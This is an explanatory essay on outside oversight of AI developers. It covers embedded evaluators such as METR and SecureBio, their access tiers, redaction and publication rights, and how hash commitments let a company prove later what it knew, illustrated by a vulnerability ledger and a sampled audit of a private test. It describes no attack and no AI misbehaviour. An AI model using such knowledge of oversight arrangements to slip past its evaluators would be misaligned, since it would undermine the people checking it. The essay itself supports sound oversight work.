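In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access comparable to an employee's. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Their objection is reasonable, because an auditor that depends on a client for other income has a reason to soften its criticism.

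Terms for METR followed on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted content. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that METR can publish without prior approval.

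Outside reviewers' right to object publicly to redactions is valuable. If a reviewer such as METR writes that a removed passage would change a reader's view of the risk, it warns readers that something important is missing and tells anyone trying to evade the safeguard almost nothing. A company that redacts too much would also face repeated complaints from the reviewers it invited.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the second tier receive less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

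SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, is in the first tier. For now, the evaluator with the most relevant expertise for these safeguards therefore has the weakest publication rights. Extra care is reasonable because a careless sentence about biology could do more harm than one about research automation, but Anthropic could remove hazardous passages, as it does with METR, instead of requiring approval for the whole review. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

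These arrangements are voluntary, and Anthropic can choose whom to invite. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's terms for METR are better than that report suggested. OpenAI's promise is harder to judge without comparable terms.

### Committing to a secret with a hash

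Every substitute so far involves trusting someone who has seen the secret. Cryptography offers a smaller guarantee that needs less trust. It lets a company prove later that it had a particular document today, without showing the document to anyone now. Suppose the company has found a serious flaw in someone else's software and written a report, $m$, that it can't publish until the software's owner has fixed it.

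1. The company draws a long random number, $r$, and keeps it with the report.
2. It joins the two and computes their hash, $c = H(r \,\|\, m)$.
3. It publishes $c$ somewhere that outsiders can copy and date.
4. After the repair, it publishes both $m$ and $r$.
5. Anyone can now compute the hash again and compare it with $c$.

The company can't alter the report in the meantime without being detected, because changing even one comma would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second document with the same hash. Outsiders also can't work backwards from $c$ to the report.

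The random number protects documents that people could guess. If a company committed to a classifier threshold such as 0.65 by hashing it without a random number, a reader could hash every two-decimal value from 0.00 to 1.00 and immediately find the match. Plain hashes of short DNA sequences have the same weakness. If the company included a 256-bit random number, the reader would have to guess that number as well.

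A matching hash proves that this exact text existed when the company published $c$. It doesn't prove that the text is true or that the company found the flaw itself. Publishing $c$ doesn't force the company to reveal anything later. A dishonest company could commit to ten contradictory forecasts and reveal only the one that came true, unless outsiders can see that there were ten.

Anthropic used this method for unpatched vulnerabilities in 2026. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it said it was providing hashes of the details of many flaws and would reveal the specifics once fixes were in place. The announcement referred readers to a post by its Red Team, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). On 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 7,349 commitments. The company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities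 to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12%.

Each entry reveals more over time. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the public sees only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has sent the report, the ledger also shows the severity and the date of discovery. The project's name and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger with their hashes, which makes it harder to commit to many claims and quietly drop the bad ones.

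Anthropic explains that the dates in the ledger come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. An entry dated 1 March therefore does not prove cryptographically that the report existed on 1 March. Outsiders can be sure only that it existed by the time somebody independent saved a copy of the ledger showing that hash.

Software flaws suit this method because most of them eventually become safe to describe. The answers to a test on biological weapons may never be safe, so a developer that committed to them could open the commitment only to an auditor, but that would still be useful. For example, a private test might have 300 questions, each with its own random number and published hash. The developer reports a score, and the auditor then asks to see 20 questions chosen at random. If 30 of the 300 are badly written, the auditor has about an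 89% chance of seeing at least one. The developer can't swap in better questions after hearing which 20 the auditor wants, because their hashes wouldn't match.
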